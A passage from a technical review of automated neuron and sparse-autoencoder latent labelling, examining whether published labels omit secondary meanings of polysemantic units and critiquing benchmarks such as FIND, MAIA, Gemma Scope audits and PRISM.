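where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. To check the one-concept units, Schwettmann and colleagues collected words that people associated with each concept. These words had an average activation of 0.85, and words belonging to other concepts had an average of 0.08. Some units were much weaker than that. The average for matching words was 0.99 for physics but only 0.38 for hiking, so a unit that combined those two might have one strong sense and one weak one by accident.

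The explainers were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2. They either chose their own test words, described a unit from ten supplied words and their activations, or started from the supplied words and then ran further tests. Unlike many of the prompts used on real units, their prompt included a warning that there might be several concepts and an instruction to describe them all. It also included a request for "a good simple description" that explains "most of the function behavior", which could encourage an explainer to leave out a lesser concept.

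Each description's score was how often a second model could use it to pick, from three words, the only one that belonged to the unit's concept or concepts. Guessing gives 0.33. GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.56 when it chose its own words to test and 0.89 when it used the supplied words, whether or not it then ran its own tests. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the lower score to a narrow search. The explainers tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a unit for arachnids. The same habit could cause an explainer to miss a second concept after finding the first.

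Schwettmann and colleagues found complex functions usually harder to describe than simple ones, but they did not count how often a description named both concepts. The scores can't supply that number. If a description names one concept of two and the test words are evenly split between them, the scoring model picks the right word in half the tests and guesses in the others, for an expected score of 0.67. An explainer that described all 140 one-concept units perfectly and named only one concept for each of the 60 mixed units would therefore average

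0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.90

GPT-4's 0.89 is equally compatible with that extreme case and with GPT-4 naming both concepts most of the time but making more mistakes elsewhere.

The supplied words could have caused omissions, because only two of the ten were related to the unit. If those two were a random draw from 20 words, ten for each concept, both would belong to the same concept 47% of the time. An explainer that ran no further tests would then have no evidence of the other concept.

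The benchmark has clearer evidence on rare behaviour in a different set of units, which map one thing to another. One returns the capital of any country, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The explainer almost always missed such exceptions. Yet its descriptions scored slightly higher on units with an exception than on units without one, even though two of the ten tests for each unit with an exception covered that exception. Schwettmann and colleagues think this happened because their test is lenient towards vague or slightly inaccurate descriptions. An exception is not a second sense, but the explainer missed a minority of the unit's behaviour and the score did not reflect the omission.

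### Artificial image neurons

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, ran a similar test with images. Their agent, MAIA, combines GPT-4V with tools for finding, generating and editing images. It forms hypotheses about a neuron, tests them on new images and writes a description. It is instructed to list every concept, separated by "OR", if there is more than one.

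The test used 85 artificial neurons. In each one, a detector searches a picture for a named concept, and a second model outlines what the detector finds. The detector's confidence serves as the neuron's activation. Some neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes. About two dozen respond to either of two concepts, such as dogs or musical instruments, and take the mean of the two activations if both are present. The rest respond to one concept only when another is also present, such as a dog with a leash. For each neuron, MAIA could also look at the 15 pictures that activated it most strongly, drawn from a large collection of captioned images.

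Human judges saw a neuron's true label and two descriptions, and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description 73% of the time over that of MILAN, an older system that describes a fixed set of pictures. They preferred MAIA's description to a human expert's 53% of the time, and the expert's to MILAN's 83% of the time. These figures combine all three kinds of neuron and, like those for FIND, don't show how often a description named both concepts. For a neuron that responds to trains or instruments, judges would choose "trains" over "outdoor scenes" even though it omits instruments.

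Rott Shaham and colleagues also used generated pictures to measure how well a label predicts activations, and they tried to account for incomplete labels. For each neuron, MAIA, MILAN and the human experts each supply a label, and a language model turns each label into seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for pictures that shouldn't. The researchers pool all 42 prompts. Another model then picks the seven prompts that best fit each label and the seven that fit it least, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on the pictures generated from the two sets.

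Pooling helps if one of three labels for a neuron that responds to trains or dogs is just "trains". Suppose the other two labels mention both concepts and produce seven dog prompts between them. With the 21 prompts for neutral pictures, that makes 28 prompts unrelated to trains, and a random seven of those would include nearly two dogs on average. The dogs activate the neuron, which reveals that the label is missing a concept. If all three labels omit dogs, the pool will probably contain few or no dogs, and the omission will lower the label's score little or not at all.

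An agent that runs its own experiments can still miss one of a neuron's meanings. When a generated picture activated a neuron more strongly than any of the examples, MAIA sometimes stopped testing and wrote a description that fitted only that picture. *AnyBottle* (2026) used the MAIA agent on units from trained image models and allowed it up to 25 rounds of experiments before it had to conclude. The true meanings of those units are unknown, so this work can't supply the missing count either.

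### How real units differ

Artificial units have two senses because someone designed them that way, so they can't show how common mixed units are in real networks, how many senses those units have, or how rare the less common senses are. One sense of a real neuron can be 50 times as common as another, but in FIND the explainer tests single words, and no concept is that much more common than another. An explainer that finds both concepts in FIND might still miss a real neuron's rarer sense.

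The OR rule is also simpler than a real neuron, which adds up weighted inputs. Two senses together may activate a real neuron more strongly than either alone, and some contexts may suppress one sense but not the other. MAIA's artificial neurons average the two activations, so adding a faint dog to a picture of a clear instrument lowers the activation.

Several of the two-concept image neurons aren't strictly polysemantic, because their two concepts are related. The pairs include truck and train, dog and horse, and red and purple, which could be fairly summarised as "vehicles", "animals" and "warm and purplish colours". A method could do well on these neurons without distinguishing between unrelated meanings.

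The designers could also use only named concepts that the detector can find. Rott Shaham and colleagues say this limits their neurons to simple concepts. Some real neurons respond to spokes around a centre, a pattern that flower petals and bicycle wheels share, and the detector can't imitate them. An explainer might label such a neuron "flowers or bicycle wheels" and appear to have found two senses when there is only one.

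## Audits of published labels: how often meanings go undocumented

Nobody appears to have counted how often published labels leave out a secondary sense. That would require comparing each label with a list of the unit's senses, and none of the main audits includes such a list. Some studies, including *NeuronScope*, count the meanings of individual neurons but not how many of those meanings an existing label covers. The audits do show that labels are often incomplete, particularly for neurons. The most detailed analysis of the errors, in GPT-2 XL, found that most involved a coherent concept unrelated to the label. This is good evidence that labels miss meanings, but it doesn't show how often.

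### One neuron, three plausible labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, after reading the activating examples themselves. BERT is a language model that can represent a whole sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the list as a neuron and looked for the sentences with the highest values in four collections, which held 624,712 sentences in all: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and sentences from online novels.

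On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meanings of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and described an event, such as a football club announcing talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who labelled the neuron from a single collection would have found a label that seemed to fit and missed the other two patterns.

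Pooling the collections might not have helped. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from each pair of collections and found that their ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. The strongest examples in a pooled set would therefore often come from one collection, and the label would describe only the pattern found there.

To see how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets and 4 of the 29 random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. That average is probably based on very few neurons, because the published breakdown lists only five neuron sets from Quora. If the breakdown is complete, at most five neurons had sets from all four collections.

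The figure of 2.5 is not a reliable estimate of the average number of senses, because the annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets for random directions. A random direction is an arbitrary weighting of the 768 numbers, and there is no reason to think BERT learned a concept for it. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together and each collection occupies its own region, so the top ten sentences from one collection tend to be close together and similar whatever the direction. Some of the patterns probably also depended on the annotator's judgement, since one annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

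Geva and colleagues reported a higher figure in 2020, an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. But a pattern is not always a separate meaning, and neither study compared its patterns with an existing label.

### Auditing the GPT-2 labels

OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, making them available for researchers to audit. The labels, short explanations written by GPT-4, captured more than half the variance in activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Capturing half the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. In the earlier calculation for an idealised, rarely active unit, a label that misses half the activations gets this score, so even some of these 5,203 labels could be missing a large secondary meaning.

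Only some of the other 98% are mixed neurons whose labels omit a meaning. A label also scores badly if the neuron follows no describable pattern, if the wording is vague, or if the simulator misapplies the label. Some low scores are due to the explainer, since Bills and colleagues found that humans wrote better explanations than GPT-4 and that larger explainer models scored higher than smaller ones.

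Much of the difficulty seems to come from the neurons themselves. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment in which the OpenAI team searched for weighted combinations of neurons that were easier to explain than single neurons. The team alternated between writing a label for a combination and adjusting the weights to raise that label's score. In layer 10, the combinations scored 0.718 on average and single neurons scored 0.147. GPT-4 could evidently write and apply a good label when it was given something easier to describe. The comparison favours the combinations, since the procedure optimised them for the score, and a neuron can be hard to describe even if it doesn't have several meanings.

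Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the labels that had done best. They counted about 1,700 neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%, and drew 300 of them at random. They tested each label in two ways:

1. To measure precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron was active on them.
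2. To measure recall, the researchers searched a large corpus for words and phrases that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the label.

They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

Average precision was 0.64, average recall was 0.50 and average F1 was 0.56. On average, the neurons were inactive on more than a third of the words that fit their labels, and half of the words that did activate them did not fit the labels. The labels were still informative, because F1 dropped to zero when the researchers paired them with random neurons. Among these 300 labels, the original simulation score did not indicate which ones were accurate, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

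### Which of the errors are missing senses

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak, and some weak activations may be noise. They also inspected 100 labels that had recall errors and found several kinds of error. A recall of 0.50 therefore does not mean that half of each neuron's activity belongs to undocumented senses.

At least six of the 100 involved opposites. One neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point", and the neuron responded about equally to both. The label is too narrow, but a neuron that responds to the size or importance of a change still has a single meaning.

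A neuron labeled "days of the week" was also active on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". The label wrongly predicted activity on some days that did not follow "on". Perhaps the neuron detects certain names after that preposition. If so, one description of the grammar would be more accurate than a list of two seemingly unrelated meanings, days of the week and internet companies.

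In most of the error cases, though, the neuron was active on inputs that were unrelated to the label but still formed coherent concepts. These inputs are the best evidence so far that published labels omit meanings, since they look like meanings the label missed. If "most" refers to the 100 labels, more than 50 of them left out a meaning. That still wouldn't tell us how common omissions are, because Huang and colleagues chose those labels for having recall errors and give no exact count. We also don't know how the pattern changes among the 99.4% of labels with lower scores.

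The wording of the labels makes it hard to count undocumented meanings exactly. More than 30% of the GPT-2 labels contain the phrase "related to", and the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" uses similar wording. If the neuron with that label also responds to pasta, one auditor could record a missing meaning and another could decide that the label already covers it.

### Latents and the choice of examples

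Labels describe latents better than they describe neurons. In Gemma 2 9B, the model Paulo and colleagues studied most closely, the median detection score was 0.74 for latents of the larger autoencoder and 0.59 for neurons, even though they had made the neurons easier to interpret by counting only the 32 most active on each token. Latents paired with random labels scored 0.51, so the neuron labels were not much better than guessing.

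Paulo and colleagues also compared labels written from the strongest examples with ones written from examples across the whole range of activations. They used more than 500 latents and tested each label on 100 non-activating texts and 100 activating ones, ten from each band of activation strength. They scored the labels using detection, fuzzing and an embedding score. For the embedding score, a small model converts the label and the texts into vectors, and the score measures how reliably activating texts lie closer to the label than non-activating texts do.

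| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Evenly from ten bands | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

All figures are medians. Labels from the whole range of activations did slightly better on fuzzing and detection, and slightly worse on the embedding score, than labels from a narrower range. If both had the same false alarm rate, a detection gap of 0.02 would mean that the labels from the narrower range missed an extra 4% or so of activations. The true loss is probably larger, because those labels were better at rejecting non-activating texts, which offset some of their misses in the detection score. Their accuracy also fell faster as activations got weaker.

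Showing the explainer only the strongest examples therefore reduces coverage, as the calculation predicted, but usually only modestly. The latent for "buffer" and "Buffy" gained far more from wider sampling than is typical. The comparison can't reveal a sense that both kinds of label omit, and Paulo and colleagues had told the explainer not to list possible interpretations in either case. Lower coverage also doesn't always mean that the label has missed a sense, since the weaker activations may be variants of the main meaning or noise.

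### Sensitivity is a different problem

A latent can also fail to activate on text its label describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a latent activates on texts similar to its activating examples. For example, a latent that activates on some harmful requests but not on others has low sensitivity.

They measured it without using labels. For each latent, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples and had it write ten similar texts, then recorded how many activated the latent. To check that the new texts were similar, human raters examined 62 that had failed to activate their latents and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the latent.

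The main test used an autoencoder with a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Most of these latents did well, so Parkhamchuk and Payne are wrong to cite this work as showing that the majority of interpretable latents have poor sensitivity. The figures may somewhat overstate or understate the sensitivity of latents in general, because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that stopped responding when they shortened the text, which removed most of their sample.

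When a latent has low sensitivity, its label covers things that don't activate it. A missing sense is roughly the opposite, because the latent activates on things that its label doesn't cover. A latent that always responds to both bread-making and chess could have perfect sensitivity even if its published label mentioned only bread, because GPT-4.1-mini would write new texts about both topics and all of them would activate the latent.

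In the preliminary experiments, when Tian and colleagues added automatically written descriptions to the prompt, the new texts became less likely to activate the latent. After reading samples, they suspect that the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise. According to *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), explanations of latents also tend to be too broad and fail to take polysemanticity into account. However, neither remark shows how often labels omit a meaning, which is a different fault from being too broad.

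### The Gemma Scope audit

Parkhamchuk and Payne inspected labels one by one. They took the first 50 latents from layer 20 of an autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the latents using Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the procedure that Paulo and colleagues developed. The researchers also obtained a human label for each latent as a baseline.

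A good label had to account for most of the latent's activations, take one or two short sentences, allow for edge cases and weaker activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels, or 38%, failed at least one of these five criteria.

| Reason for failure | Labels |
|---|---|
| Insensitive: too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Latent better described by its effect on the output | 7 |
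| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

The sample is so small that the result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 26% to 52%. A bigger problem for counting missing senses is that the audit has no separate category for polysemanticity. A label that omitted a sense would most naturally count as too narrow, but the seven insensitive labels also include ones that were too broad. The number of labels missing a sense could also exceed seven, because a label that names only the dominant sense can account for most of a latent's activations and so meet the first criterion. Whether it fails another criterion depends on how hard the auditor looks for weaker or rarer examples.

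Many faults in the other categories have nothing to do with a second sense. One wrong label described a latent as detecting short substrings, when it responds to tokens that end in "u". One unclear label spent 89 words listing weekday markers and tokens from time ranges, although all of them were temporal information in formal event announcements. A program that counted the items in that list might classify the latent as having many meanings.

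The seven output-related latents are harder to classify. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, because many kinds of sentence can lead up to such a word. Someone who looked only at the inputs might record several unrelated senses, but the latent has one easily described effect on the output.

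Latent 7 is the only latent in the post explicitly suspected of being polysemantic. An automated agent proposed this and tested four theories in five rounds. It then tried 45 times to reword its label, seeking a 2% improvement in the score, without investigating further. The human label says the latent responds to grammatical words in nonstandard uses, which is a single meaning, if an unusual one. The agent's proposal is therefore weak evidence that even this latent is mixed.

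### When the fuller label scores worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne built the agent to correct the kinds of failure they had found. They compared its labels with Delphi's and with those of human interpretability researchers, who could test their own prompts and see how changing a latent's activation affected the output. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the labels for 27 latents.

| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Latents on which this label scored highest |
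|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human labels better than the automatic ones, and the humans wrote them to meet all five criteria. Taken at face value, though, the results make the human labels look far worse.

The clearest case is the "so far" latent, for which Delphi's short label scored 97.5% on detection and the fuller human label, which adds "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Every text that fits the short label also fits the longer one, so if the scorer had applied both correctly, the longer one could have scored lower only by wrongly matching more non-activating texts. Assuming the test contained equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, it would have had to match about 80% of the non-activating ones, but "thus far" and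 "to date" are far less common than that.

The scorer must therefore have misapplied the longer label, perhaps because its wording is complicated. The label names "to" as an active word before giving the phrase "to date", so a scorer that overlooked the second half could have marked almost any sentence containing "to". Scoring the plain list "so far, thus far or to date" on the same texts would show how much of the loss came from the wording.

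If the latent does respond to all three phrases, the fuller label is better, but only slightly. Assuming a perfect scorer, a detection score of 97.5% means that the short label missed at most 5% of the activating texts in the test, so the two extra phrases can't have mattered much there. The three phrases are also variants of one meaning, so this is not an example of an unrelated sense going undocumented.

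Other results also suggest that the problem lies with the scorer. The human label for latent 7 scored 30.5% on detection, although it was accurate when the researchers tested it by hand. An uninformative label would score about 50%, so the scorer seems to have applied this label backwards. Human labels came within two points of the automatic ones on the embedding score, which does not require a language model to follow the label as an instruction.

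Human labels can score as well as a model's. When Paulo and colleagues compared human labels for 100 latents with labels by Llama 3.1 70B, the median detection score was 0.74 for both. Parkhamchuk and Payne's human labels may have scored worse because their experts had to cover edge cases and effects on the output, which made the labels harder to apply. Labels with more than one part can also score high, as the one for "buffers" and "Buffy" did.

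Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that some scores are low because the latents have no clean one-sentence description. They grouped the 27 latents by the share of total activation that came from the single most common token. The best score by any method averaged 91.6% for the five latents where that share was at least half, and 76.7% for the five where it was below a tenth. The researchers call this difference weak evidence that the latents themselves limit the scores, which seems right given such small groups. A latent that responds to many different tokens might be polysemantic, but it might equally respond to one abstract theme.

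### What a prevalence study would have to measure

To measure how often labels omit a sense, researchers would first have to identify each unit's senses without looking at its label. They would draw units at random from several layers and models, sampling neurons and latents separately. For each unit, they would collect activating texts across the full range of activation strengths and from more than one kind of source, because texts from a single source may not show what a unit does elsewhere, as happened with neuron 221 in BERT.

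Detecting rarer senses requires more texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues required at least three sentences to count a pattern. For a 95% chance of drawing at least three texts with a given sense, a study needs about 126 random activating texts if the sense makes up 5% of activations, and about 320 if it is 50 times rarer than the dominant sense. Generated texts are a poor substitute because, as EleutherAI notes, a model asked to write examples for a label can miss some of the ways a latent activates.

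At least two people would then sort the texts into senses, following a rule fixed in advance for when to merge variants and facets. They would also sort random sets of texts, without knowing which sets were random, to show how often they find patterns by chance. The researchers would need to test each proposed sense on new texts. For the "days of the week" neuron, they would compare days and company names with and without "on" before them. They should also check whether apparently unrelated inputs have the same effect on the model's output, as with the latent for reputation.

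The researchers would look at the published label only after that, and then decide whether it covers each sense. People should make this decision, because an automatic score mixes omissions with false alarms and the scorer's own mistakes. Labels vague enough to cover almost anything would need their own category, or they would count as complete.

Estimating a rate near 20% to within five percentage points would take about 250 units, five times as many as in the Gemma Scope audit. At 126 texts per unit, that is more than 31,000 texts. A language model could sort the texts first, provided people checked a random sample of its work.

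The study should report both the share of units with an undocumented sense above some minimum size and the share of activations that belong to undocumented senses, because the two can differ widely. If every unit had one undocumented sense that made up 2% of its activations, and the minimum were 1%, the first figure would be 100% and the second 2%.

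## Language-model experiments: clustering examples before labelling

An explainer that receives 18 texts about bread and two about chess may leave out chess or combine the two subjects in a vague label. Sorting the examples into groups and labelling each group can prevent this. A program can also sort far more examples than an explainer can read at once, so the sample is less likely to miss rare senses. The labels can only be as good as the sorting, and two methods for language models sort in quite different ways.

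### Neuron embeddings

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, compared examples using the numbers from which the neuron computes its activation. A neuron receives a list of numbers, h, and has a weight for each of them, w. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. Foote stops before the addition and keeps the list of products, the neuron embedding:

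e = h ⊙ w

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry.

The multiplication matters because h contains a lot of information that doesn't affect the neuron. For example, if h has entries for baking, chess, chattiness and the past tense, and the neuron's weights are (1, 1, 0, 0), only the baking and chess entries affect the neuron.

| Text | h | e |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty bread recipe | (2, 0, 4, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
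| History of bread | (2, 0, 0, 4) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Chatty chess blog | (0, 2, 4, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists, so it is 0 for lists that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. In h, the recipe is 0.8 from the history of bread and 0.2 from the chess blog, so a clustering program would group the two chatty texts. In e, the recipe is 0 from the history of bread and 1 from the chess blog, so the program would group the two bread texts.

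Foote's clustering is hierarchical. Each example starts as its own cluster, and the program keeps merging the closest clusters until no two are within a distance of 0.5. A researcher then interprets each remaining cluster as one behaviour of the neuron.

Foote applied this to every neuron in the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. The examples came from 10,000 web texts and had to reach at least 75% of the neuron's highest known activation. Foote kept the first 100 examples that passed this threshold, rather than the strongest 100, to capture more variety. Each example contributed one embedding, taken from the token where the activation peaked.

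The examples for one neuron in layer 7 formed six clusters. Two of them concerned numbers of events, and the hierarchy placed these two close together. A reader can therefore see that they are related and decide whether to count them as separate senses. According to Foote, neurons with several related but distinct behaviours are quite common in GPT-2 Small.

Another neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, with almost 50 examples of the common behaviour for every example of the rare one. The share of 1 in 51 in the earlier calculations comes from this neuron. Someone reading its examples in order would probably settle on a single meaning long before reaching an exception. But with at most 100 examples per neuron, only one or two would show the rare behaviour. If there were two in 100, the true share among such strong activations could be from about 0.2% to 7%. The method made these examples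 easy to notice, but a researcher would need more of them before calling the behaviour a sense.

Foote also clustered the examples using h alone. The figures are medians over all neurons.

| Representation | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| h alone | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Neuron embedding | 0.21 | 0.73 |

Some of this separation comes from the threshold. Foote's diagrams show the average distance between two clusters at each merge. If the program merged clusters according to that average, clusters that stay separate must be at least 0.5 apart, and examples in the same cluster must average less than 0.5, whatever the data. But the gap is wider with neuron embeddings, 0.52 against 0.32, which suggests that the weights remove irrelevant information, as intended. Tight clusters still need not correspond to meanings that a person would recognise. Foote's evidence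 that they do consists of individual neurons and an informal impression that the clusters contain fewer errors. Foote did not generate or score any labels, so the experiment can't show whether sorting the examples this way improves the labels.

### How PRISM works

PRISM, the method of Kopf and colleagues, does generate labels, five for every unit:

1. Run excerpts of 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, through the model and average the unit's activation over each excerpt. Take 1,000 excerpts spaced across the top 1% of these averages.
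2. Convert each excerpt into a vector using a separate model, a sentence encoder, which gives similar texts similar vectors. Divide the vectors into five clusters with k-means, a procedure that places k centres so as to make the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre as small as it can.
3. From each cluster, give Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts with the highest averages, with the most active tokens in square brackets, and have it write a short label for what they share.

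The labelling prompt still discourages lists and calls for "overarching concepts". Each cluster is therefore labelled much as the standard procedure labels a whole unit, and a cluster that still mixes meanings can get a vague label. The procedure takes about nine minutes per unit on one high-end GPU. At that rate, labelling all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL on a single GPU would take more than five years.

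PRISM includes two kinds of score. One is the polysemanticity score, for which the sentence encoder converts a unit's five labels into vectors and the average similarity between them is the score. A low score means the labels differ widely, which Kopf and colleagues take as a sign that the unit is polysemantic.

The other kind measures how well each label fits the unit. Gemini writes ten texts to match the label, and the researchers compare the unit's average activation on these texts with that on 1,000 stock texts. They use two of the metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues tested. The first is inverse AUC, which the researchers call AUC. It is 0.5 by chance and at most 1. The second is MAD, which they divide by the standard deviation of the activations on the stock texts.

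PRISM's featured example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. These three labels each have an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, which looks like strong evidence that the neuron has three separate meanings.

The label about indefinite articles makes this hard to believe. Nearly every English text of any length, including the stock texts, contains "a" or "an", so a text written to include them should not stand out. If the neuron is much more active on the generated texts, they probably differ from the stock texts in some other way, such as style or length. The three labels could also overlap, since a chatty personal story contains many phrases like "a few years".

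### The best of five labels

Kopf and colleagues tested PRISM on two sets of neurons and two sets of latents. They chose 60 units at random from each model, 20 from each of three layers, except for GPT-2 Small, which had 59. The other methods in the comparison give each unit one label:

- GPT-Explain is the set of labels that OpenAI published for GPT-2 XL.
- Transluce-Explain and Neuronpedia are also existing sets of labels.
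- Output-Centric takes account of a unit's effect on the model's output.
- MaxAct uses PRISM's prompt on the five most strongly activating of 10,000 texts.

The table gives average AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small latents | Gemma Scope latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | – | 0.54 (0.46–0.63) | 0.53 (0.49–0.58) | 0.60 (0.50–0.69) |
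| GPT-Explain | 0.64 (0.56–0.73) | – | – | – |
| Transluce-Explain | – | 0.59 (0.51–0.67) | – | – |
| Neuronpedia | – | – | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) | 0.62 (0.53–0.72) |
| Output-Centric | – | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) | 0.57 (0.53–0.62) | 0.58 (0.49–0.67) |
| PRISM, mean of five | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) | 0.52 (0.48–0.55) | 0.51 (0.50–0.53) | 0.43 (0.39–0.46) |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) | 0.57 (0.53–0.61) | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) |

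(The published results also include a MaxAct score for GPT-2 XL, but it is identical to the one for GPT-2 Small. The accompanying figure of 11.86% corresponds to 7 units out of 59, which is impossible with 60, so it is probably a copying error.)

PRISM's best label scored highest on both sets of neurons and tied with Output-Centric on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma Scope it scored below all three single-label methods, including Output-Centric (0.58), but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance.

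PRISM's main result is its lead on GPT-2 XL, where it scored 0.85 and GPT-Explain scored 0.64. But PRISM had five attempts at labelling each neuron, while GPT-Explain had one. PRISM's average label scored 0.65, almost the same as GPT-Explain's. On the other three sets of units, its average label scored below every single-label method.

If the clusters really were meanings of the unit, most labels would score well, so the mean shouldn't be too harsh a measure for a method designed to find several meanings. A label for a real secondary sense should still get a high AUC, as chess would in the earlier bread-and-chess example. A monosemantic unit shouldn't lower the mean much either, since its five labels should all describe the same thing.

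Kopf and colleagues ran controls on GPT-2 XL that show how much the extra attempts help. They gave each neuron labels that PRISM had written for other neurons, and had Gemini label random groups of random excerpts. In a separate experiment, they ran PRISM on the quarter of excerpts with the lowest activations.

| Source of the five labels | Best of five | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM as normal | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) |
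| Excerpts with the lowest activations | 0.69 (0.61–0.77) | 0.53 (0.49–0.57) |
| Random excerpts in random groups | 0.68 (0.59–0.76) | 0.54 (0.50–0.58) |
| Labels for other neurons | 0.65 (0.56–0.74) | 0.52 (0.48–0.57) |

The best of five labels written for other neurons scores as well as the single label GPT-Explain writes for the neuron being tested. Kopf and colleagues describe the AUCs in the random conditions as almost random, which is true of the means but not of the best scores.

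Chance explains much of this. With only ten generated texts, the AUC of an uninformative label typically falls about 0.09 above or below 0.5, and the highest of five such scores averages about 0.61. The same problem affects MAD. Kopf and colleagues report the share of units with a positive difference, which on GPT-2 XL was 92% for PRISM's best label and 65% for GPT-Explain. But if each of five labels had an independent 50% chance of a positive difference, 97% of units would have at least one.

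The controls also show that PRISM's labels are informative. Correct labels beat reassigned ones by 0.20 on the best score and 0.13 on the mean. Sampling from the top quarter of activations instead of the top 1% did not change the labels' scores.

Another weakness of these scores is that they vary widely between neurons even when the labels are random. For the reassigned labels, an interval of 0.56 to 0.74 over 60 neurons implies that individual neurons' best scores had a standard deviation of about 0.36. Since the labels were random, most of that spread must come from the neurons. Some neurons are evidently more active on almost anything Gemini writes than on the stock texts, and others are less active. Neuron 3815 may be one of the more active ones, and testing it with a few unrelated labels would be an easy way to check.

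It also means that five labels for the same neuron are far from independent measurements. The intervals for PRISM's means are narrow enough to suggest that Kopf and colleagues treated them as independent. If so, the true uncertainty could be about twice as large, and the mean of 0.43 on Gemma Scope, which looks significantly worse than chance, might be compatible with it.

### Clustering or a better single label

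PRISM differs from GPT-Explain in the number of labels, but it also uses a different explainer, longer excerpts and a different way of choosing them. Kopf and colleagues varied the number of clusters on GPT-2 XL, which helps separate the effect of clustering from the effects of these other differences.

| Clusters | Best label | Mean label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
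| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

With one cluster, PRISM does not sort the excerpts, and its single label still scores 0.75. Half of PRISM's lead over GPT-Explain is therefore unrelated to clustering. PRISM selects excerpts by their average activation, which the AUC also compares, while the OpenAI labels describe activations token by token. In addition, Gemini writes both PRISM's labels and the texts used to test them.

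When Kopf and colleagues had other language models write the test texts, PRISM's lead over GPT-Explain shrank from 0.21 to 0.04, 0.05 or 0.11, depending on the model. They point out that the ranking of the methods stayed the same, and that labels by another explainer, Qwen3 32B, did about as well as Gemini's. Both points are fair replies to the worry that the results depend entirely on Gemini, but PRISM still has the advantage of five attempts.

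As the number of clusters grows, the best label improves and the average label gets worse. The same pattern would appear if each extra cluster were just another draw from a pool of labels of uneven quality, but that does not fully explain the scores. If one of the five labels were as good as the unclustered one, at 0.75, the other four would have to average about 0.63 to give a mean of 0.65. Reassigned labels average 0.52, so the additional labels do seem to describe something about the neuron. They might name secondary senses or describe the dominant one more narrowly.

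Kopf and colleagues interpret the pattern as a trade-off between precision and coverage, but none of these scores measures coverage. In the missing labels test, AUC hardly fell when a label omitted half of what a unit does. The best-of-five score would still be 0.85 without the other four labels, which are the reason for clustering.

### Dissimilar labels

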